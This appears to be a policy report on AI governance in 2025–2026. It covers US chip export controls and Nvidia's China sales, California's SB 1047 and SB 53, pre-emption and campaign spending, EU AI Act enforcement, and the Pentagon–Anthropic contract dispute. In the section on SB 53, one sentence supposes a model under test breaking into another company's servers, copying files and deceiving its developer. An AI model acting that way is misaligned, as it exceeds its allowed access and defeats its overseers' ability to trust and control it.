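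In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained days earlier about delays at the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department had the legal authority to issue the rule, but a map of who decides about AI would also need to include the Treasury and the National Security Council.

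### Nvidia's reasons to sell

Revenue is probably not Nvidia's strongest reason to want Chinese customers, because when it can sell every chip it is able to make, customers elsewhere can replace them. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that demand was high enough that the rule would not affect total revenue. Both statements appear in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

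Nvidia's larger stake is in future competition. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. If Chinese engineers spend ten years writing for Huawei's chips, Nvidia may permanently lose the Chinese market and later have to compete with Huawei elsewhere. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, spent years making a version of this argument to American officials. Nvidia had little direct power over the decision because it couldn't issue its own export licenses, but Huang's friendship with Trump gave him an unusually good way to influence it. Even so, the administration never granted Nvidia's request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

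Huang resigned in November 2026 after press reports about his private life. The reports described a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials were investigating over chip smuggling. The officials also say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Beijing denies trying to spy on Huang. The remote-access rule came out within days of his departure, and Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November.

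Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Members of Congress were unconvinced. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, one Republican committee chair said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia has a stronger incentive to avoid prosecution than to find out where every chip goes after a lawful first sale, though the hearings and a new board committee on national security may have changed that.

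### What Beijing wants

Chinese labs and the Chinese government want different things from Nvidia. Companies like ByteDance and Tencent gain from better chips this year and can leave the national consequences to others. The government has to consider that an American president might cut off supplies at any time, as happened with the H20, and that Chinese chipmakers won't improve without large customers. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei and its competitors those customers.

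The burden falls on the labs, and the conditions of August 2026 look like an attempt to reduce it. If companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, they can train models on Nvidia's hardware while buying Chinese chips for their data centres at home. This would also make the November rule more painful for Beijing than a ban on direct sales, which Beijing was already blocking. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures.

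China's most powerful countermeasure is its control over supplies of critical minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, China retaliated against the widening chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during the wider tariff dispute, it required licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery. It extended these controls that October.

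Those restrictions helped push Washington into the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the ban and the October measures for about a year, and in November 2026 extended the suspensions into January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes an analyst who stresses that the general licensing system and the ban on sales to American military users remain. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chinese officials can therefore apply pressure by processing applications slowly, without announcing anything.

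Beijing had a good reason not to do more in November. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* calls Trump "Xi's best option", because other parts of his administration were behind the new rule and cutting rare earth supplies again would destroy the truce. Each interruption also weakens the threat of another, because it gives American and allied governments more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, just as each American chip ban gives China a reason to pay for chip factories. But a refinery takes years to build, so the threat will probably remain credible through several more rounds of negotiation.

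### Will the controls last?

Washington has shown that it can restrict the legal supply of chips. It is harder to predict whether it will continue to, because the president can loosen the rules almost alone and has treated them as something to bargain with. Before the November summit with Xi, reporters asked Trump about the divisions in his administration, and he said that he didn't want to insult China just before getting there. The remote-access rule took effect on the day the two men met. In the same week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The original policy fixed a limit in 2022, which falls further behind the frontier every year. A limit that rose with each new generation of chips would instead keep China a constant distance behind.

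Congress is pushing against chip sales. Senators of both parties attacked Huang at the December hearing, where the committee's chairman spoke of a race with a single winner. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. From January 2027 they can hold hearings, delay appointments and attach conditions to spending, but overriding a Trump veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber. Such a majority is more plausible on chip sales than on most subjects, because Republicans are among the angriest critics.

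A forecast about the controls should refer to chips or licences, because the text of the rules can be a poor guide to how BIS applies them. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. BIS could likewise leave the remote-access rule in place and approve most applications. One could forecast, for example, that if the truce continues past 10 January 2027, BIS will license at least one data centre outside the United States to serve a Chinese AI company above the threshold by July. That forecast can be tested, provided BIS or the company discloses the licence. It is conditional on the truce because the truce's end would remove Trump's main reason for restraint, whatever happened in the separate AI dialogue the two governments had agreed to hold.

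### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Determining directly how the controls affected Chinese labs would require knowing what those labs would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Researchers instead measure how many chips China gets and how good its models are.

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. American prosecutors announced a case in December 2025 involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is a few thousand chips. Court cases give a minimum, since they cover only the smugglers who were caught. The larger estimates don't show who ended up with the chips. A single data centre with 140,000 of them could complete a training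 run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The same chips might never train a frontier model if they were scattered among dozens of buyers, though they could run existing models for customers.

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The number has certainly changed since, and it was an estimate by an official defending his own policy. A count of chips also leaves out their speed, their reliability and the supply of fast memory. Products sold under a Chinese name are not always Chinese, either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington group, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC. The November rule tightened the checks manufacturers must make on unfamiliar customers.

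Market share is also a poor measure of quality. According to the headline of James's article, domestic chips cornered the Chinese market, but they did so while the Chinese government was holding the main competitor's products in Hong Kong.

Comparisons of models come closer to measuring what the controls were meant to affect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It combined scores on many tests into one index, then measured how long Chinese labs took to match each level American models reached. Some researchers compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, because Chinese labs release most of their best models openly. That comparison misstates the gap between the countries if a Chinese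 lab keeps its strongest model private or an American lab releases a good open one. Any index of public tests can also overstate the ability of models trained with those tests in mind.

Tests of a single skill can give different results from averages over many subjects. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that the best American model it tried solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Skill at breaking into computer systems is closer to security officials' concerns than an average score is. But the result covers one Chinese developer on one date, comes from the department that runs the export controls, and predates several generations of models on both sides. A gap in cyber skills may also reflect what a lab chose to train for.

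A rough calculation helps to connect chips with months. Suppose that the computing power used for the best models grows fourfold each year and that nothing else matters. A lab with a fraction r of the leader's computing power would then be behind by

lag in years = ln(1/r) / ln 4

A lab with half the leader's computing power would be six months behind, and one with a tenth would be about twenty months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to a little under half. Chinese labs may well have had less than that, in which case they made up some of the difference with better methods or by training on the output of American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of such training in early 2025. A large cut in chips can therefore produce what looks like a small delay. If the controls halved the computing power of Chinese labs, they would have set those labs back six months.

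None of these measures isolates the effect of the controls. American labs also had more money, an earlier start and easier access to foreign researchers, so they might have led without any controls. Since mid-2025, Beijing's own restrictions have also contributed to the shortage.

### The case for the controls and the case against

The case for the controls rests mainly on how the buyers behave. Smugglers risk prison to bring in chips, and Chinese companies rent them abroad at some inconvenience, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were as good. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but he was also in a position to know. Supporters expect the effect to grow, because Chinese labs trained their early successes partly on chips bought before the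 limits tightened, and those chips are ageing while American companies install newer ones. They see DeepSeek's success with the H800 as evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn, and think it reveals little about how well a better limit would work.

Opponents reply that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior chips from Huawei. Afterwards, they had to prepare for Nvidia being unable to supply them, and their orders paid for Huawei's next design. If Chinese chips eventually become good enough, the United States will have given up both the sales and its leverage for a delay of perhaps a year. Chinese chipmakers will then also be able to supply countries that would otherwise have bought American chips.

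The H200 episode weakens the opponents' case but doesn't refute it. Washington offered much better chips than before and Beijing turned most of them away, so renewed sales evidently don't end China's drive for self-sufficiency, which began years before 2022. But the events also fit the opponents' possible reply that Beijing had learned from three years of bans not to rely on American promises, and that the offer came too late to change this.

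A ban on chips raises Chinese demand for domestic substitutes, while a ban on lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment limits how many of those substitutes China can make. Someone who fully accepts the case against chip controls could therefore still want to keep the Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment. The combination most likely to help Chinese chipmakers would be a strict ban on Nvidia's products and loose controls on equipment, which is one reason Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions deserve as much attention as Nvidia's sales.

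## California's laws on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill on the same subject by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The state Senate supported both about equally, passing SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*) and SB 53 by 29 to 8 in the final vote (LegiScan, *CA SB53*).

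Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, 2024) and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but only 48 votes in the Assembly, and the legislature hadn't overridden a governor for more than forty years. In practice, Newsom was a veto player nobody could bypass, so the bills or his reasons must explain the two outcomes.

### From safety rules to disclosure

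The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and SB 53 both concerned models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did with such models, while SB 53 mostly regulates what they publish. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
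|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, among others | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
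| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but a published summary of the risks |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No requirement |
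| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The most important thing missing from SB 53 is SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a lab from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53, a lab can legally release such a model if it describes the risk accurately and follows its own safety framework. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

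If the computing for a model cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $150 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter, with independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and protection for contractors who reported dangers. According to the committee, legislators removed these provisions to address opponents' concerns. The last amendments appeared in print about a week before the final vote.

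### Positions and likely motives

Wiener said he wanted to reduce the risks of AI without slowing innovation. He later ran for Congress, so he probably also wanted credit for the first law of its kind in the country, which would be a reason to prefer a weak law to a second veto. The groups that sponsored SB 53 (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) also had to choose between getting part of what they wanted and getting nothing.

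Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because they feared it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The opponents probably wanted to avoid having a court judge whether a release had been reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, campaigned against the bill in the name of start-ups. Few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run, but many build on models that larger companies give away, and those companies might have stopped giving models away if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

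Members of Congress couldn't vote on the state bill, but they could influence its fate. Tech Policy Press reports that several from California, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, echoed the industry's objections. They may have agreed with those objections, or they may have been thinking of local employers and donors. Either way, their criticism made it much easier for the Democratic governor to veto a bill by a state senator from his own party.

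The opposition to SB 53 was milder and more divided. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it, and thanked Wiener for the changes he had already made. They still wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step", according to a news report that the blogger meetrajeshwar copied in *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

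Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter to the committee, it said the bill would keep competition from tempting labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The letter also suggests a more self-interested motive. Anthropic said it already did most of what the bill required, so the law would cost it little and prevent rivals from saving money by doing less. Either motive would support endorsing the bill, so the endorsement doesn't show which mattered more.

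### Why Newsom changed his answer

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

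The objection about size applies at least as well to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a test of the company's revenue. The trade associations pointed this out to the legislature in 2025, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Newsom may have sincerely believed that the threshold was a flaw, but that alone can't have decided the veto, or he would have vetoed both bills. His complaint about "stringent standards" distinguishes the bills better, because SB 53 sets few such standards.

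In a simple version of Tsebelis's model, Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53 without changing his mind. If having no law is 0 on a scale of strictness, SB 53 is 3 and SB 1047 is 8, then a governor whose ideal is 2 prefers SB 53 to no law, but prefers no law to SB 1047. The numbers are invented, but the explanation is simple and fits the fact that Newsom signed over a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before the veto.

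On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading researchers to help the state write rules (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the expert working group. Their report of June 2025 recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that someone collect reports of accidents, and that outsiders evaluate the models. The report gave Newsom the evidence he had said was missing. It also helped Wiener, who could now draft a bill around recommendations the governor had asked for.

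The group also gave Newsom political cover. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so her approval of its successor carried more weight than a long-standing supporter's. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes a joint statement in which all three of the group's leaders say the law moves towards their principle of "trust but verify". This cover probably mattered more to Newsom than the group's information, because the final bill departed from its report. The bill dropped independent audits, although the group had stressed outside evaluation, and used a revenue threshold, although the group had cautioned against defining developers by their size.

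Newsom's motives beyond his stated reasons can only be inferred. Both the veto message and the signing announcement mention that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he evidently had the industry in mind each time. He was widely expected to run for president, which gave him reasons to keep wealthy technology donors and, by 2025, to set himself apart from President Trump. The situation in Washington had also changed. The veto message pointed to forthcoming federal guidance on AI safety, while the signing announcement criticized the federal government for failing to act.

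Newsom got the narrower bill and the working group's report together, so their effects can't be separated. If he had signed a bill as strict as SB 1047 after reading the report, the group would deserve most of the credit. But he signed a weaker one, and its lighter requirements would probably have been enough to win his signature, with the group mainly making it safer to sign. According to Government Technology, he hinted at his support in a conversation with Bill Clinton the week before he signed, so by then a forecaster should have put the chance of a signature well above half.

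### New York, Illinois and the missing audits

In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom wrote that California could provide "a blueprint" for other places. New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act, which set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027. Hochul used her veto power much as Newsom had, except that she negotiated changes before deciding, while Wiener had to start again with a new bill after Newsom's veto.

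Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 leaves a lab to report on its own compliance. If the lab's framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, California's attorney general may not find out that the test was cursory unless an employee comes forward. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will have a duty to check for such failures. A lab is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for Illinois, so the state's audits may improve practice everywhere.

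California returned to the subject in September 2026 with AB 1405 and SB 813. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency and follow accepted industry standards before conducting any AI audit that state law requires. SB 53 requires no audits, so registering auditors doesn't by itself mean that frontier labs will be audited. SB 813 deals with the standards that auditors would use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed what appears to be this bill, under which an agency would publish criteria for recognising AI systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. Together the two laws would make it easier to require audits later, because opponents could no longer argue that nobody was qualified to do them.

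Not every state has moved in the same direction. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill resembling SB 53 but plans to reintroduce it.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike a state law can ask Congress to override it. A federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, which lawyers call pre-emption. The companies argue publicly that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. They probably also want to be less regulated, as they would be under a weak federal law or a ban on state laws with nothing in their place.

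The first serious federal attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. His executive order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace laws like Colorado's.

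None of this is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. EPIC is probably right about their formal power, but a lawsuit can have an effect before any judge rules. Colorado rewrote its act while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The suits may have sped up the change, though Governor Jared Polis had openly expressed misgivings when he signed the original and might have wanted a weaker version anyway. Opponents have less to attack in SB 53, since most large labs already publish something like what it requires.

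The most important bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their draft the month before would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from imposing new duties on them in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover almost exactly these subjects.

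On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a plan to turn this ban into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. If Congress required no audits and barred states from requiring their own, the Illinois audits would be at risk, but under a floor they would go ahead. Industry would then have a federal law but still face much of the variation between state laws that it wanted to escape.

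*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Fiefia, the Utah legislator, responded to the idea of a three-year ban on state AI laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Conflicting definitions do cost companies money, but a three-year ban would cover several generations of models and restrict the only legislatures that have so far passed laws on frontier AI.

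### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Groups on both sides of the dispute over state laws spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending by Leading the Future at $54 million or more and by Public First at $63 million or more.

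Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided, while Public First's won 10 of 17 (59%). These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans supported by AI committees lost. Two pro-industry committees spent about $4.8 million supporting one of them, Senator Darline Graham, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

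Money probably had more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. But the victory also led OpenAI's employees to protest so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and it mobilised advocates of regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future and Public First then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections.

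Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original act. Spending also failed to secure the support of some winners. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

Voters were in a hostile mood, and 56% said in one exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll is weak evidence of demand for laws like SB 53, because a voter worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on incident reports. It is better evidence that politicians will be afraid to look friendly to the industry.

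The election results affect pre-emption mainly by changing how many votes each party has in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can block a law that pre-empts state laws, but they need four Republican senators to pass a federal safety law. If Trump vetoed it, they would need eleven. The elections therefore made the state laws less likely to be overridden, but did not make a strong federal law likely. The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September is voluntary, so it does not override state laws.

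### Passing a law and using it

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it could have little effect if few events count as critical safety incidents. Its definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. If a model under test broke into another company's servers and copied files, hurting nobody, the lab would probably not have to report this to California unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Even deception wouldn't count if the test was designed to provoke it. SB 1047's definition could have covered such a break-in, since it included a model's unrequested actions if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

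Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on complaints from employees, but both reports will give only anonymised totals. Outsiders will see how many incidents labs reported but not which labs reported them, and a low total could mean either that the models are safe or that labs are not reporting incidents.

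The European Union has much stronger powers than California. Under its AI Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risk, which its developer must assess and reduce. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million for a failure that would bring a $1 million fine in California. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

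Four months is too short to judge this power by its fines. The Commission would normally start by asking for information, which it can do unannounced. It then has to set out its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If a case about an AI model takes as long, the first fine would come in the second half of 2028. Models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

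A shortage of staff is one reason for the delay. The Commission's AI Office reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 employees, who also handled research funding, standards and international work. A lab can assign more engineers than that to one model and pay them several times as much. The office can hire outside experts, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that seem dangerous, but neither can easily know about a problem that a lab has found only in its own tests. The Commission therefore depends heavily on the companies for evidence against them. It can threaten to fine a company for withholding documents, but this helps only if an official knows which documents to ask for.

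Trade pressure affects whether the Commission wants to act on what it finds. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Most of the labs with models above the threshold are American, and European companies rent computing power mainly from American cloud providers. The Commission fined X despite such threats, and the US government responded by barring a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, from the United States. Officials who expect a similar reaction have a reason to start with a missing document or a late reply, where the facts are simple and the fine can be small, before they try to take a popular American model off the market.

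## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

A government can also put pressure on a lab as its customer. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal agencies and all military contractors. By late November neither side had publicly given way. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but a court had stopped the government from going much further.

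### The contract and its two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never the two uses at issue. These limits existed only in contracts. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

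In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

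On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI. An exception for Anthropic would therefore have weakened a general policy. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

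At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close", but they never reached a deal.

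### What the government could do

| Lever | What it allows | Main limit | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending contracts | The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Affects only the government's own purchases | Courts left this power intact |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Exclusion from national security systems | Requires a risk of sabotage by an "adversary" | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain act | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Normally requires notice and a chance to respond | An appeals court upheld it |
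| Defense Production Act | Compulsory orders | Unclear whether it could override usage terms | Hegseth threatened it but didn't use it |
| A rival supplier | Replacement of Claude | Takes time to install and test | OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon |

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, which a large lab can probably absorb. The designation and the orders around it threatened far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the agreement's maximum value.

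Much of this threat came from an order that Hegseth had no power to give. Section 3252, a statute Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. It doesn't let him forbid contractors to use that supplier for unrelated work, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute did. But contractors that want more Pentagon work have reason to obey anyway, because officials can quietly choose someone else. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of remaining associated with it. The law firm Willkie told contractors in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a threat to designate them too.

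The Defense Production Act, by contrast, would have let the Pentagon keep Claude on terms Anthropic didn't control, because the president can use it to make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. It isn't clear that a court would have allowed this. Under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, a company can normally reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. A compulsory order would also have left the Pentagon dependent on an unwilling company to train the next model.

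Observers disagreed about which threat was harsher. Willkie saw the designation as a step back from the Defense Production Act, while Lawfare, a legal publication, called the designation and the government-wide ban "something more dramatic". For Anthropic, the answer depended on whether it cared more about its revenue or its control over Claude. The two threats also undermined each other, because Hegseth had described Anthropic in a single meeting as both potentially essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin later used the contradiction against the government.

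### What Anthropic could do

Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract and withhold future models, but it couldn't switch off the copies of Claude that the military already had. Its bargaining power came mainly from how hard they were to replace. DW reports that no other AI company had clearance for confidential military use before the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that the military was using Claude in its war with Iran to help process intelligence and targeting data. Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic but gave the Pentagon six months to replace it, which suggests they expected an immediate cut-off to do harm.

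The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. The company announced it in April for defensive cybersecurity and gave government partners access. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, began deploying Mythos at about that time.

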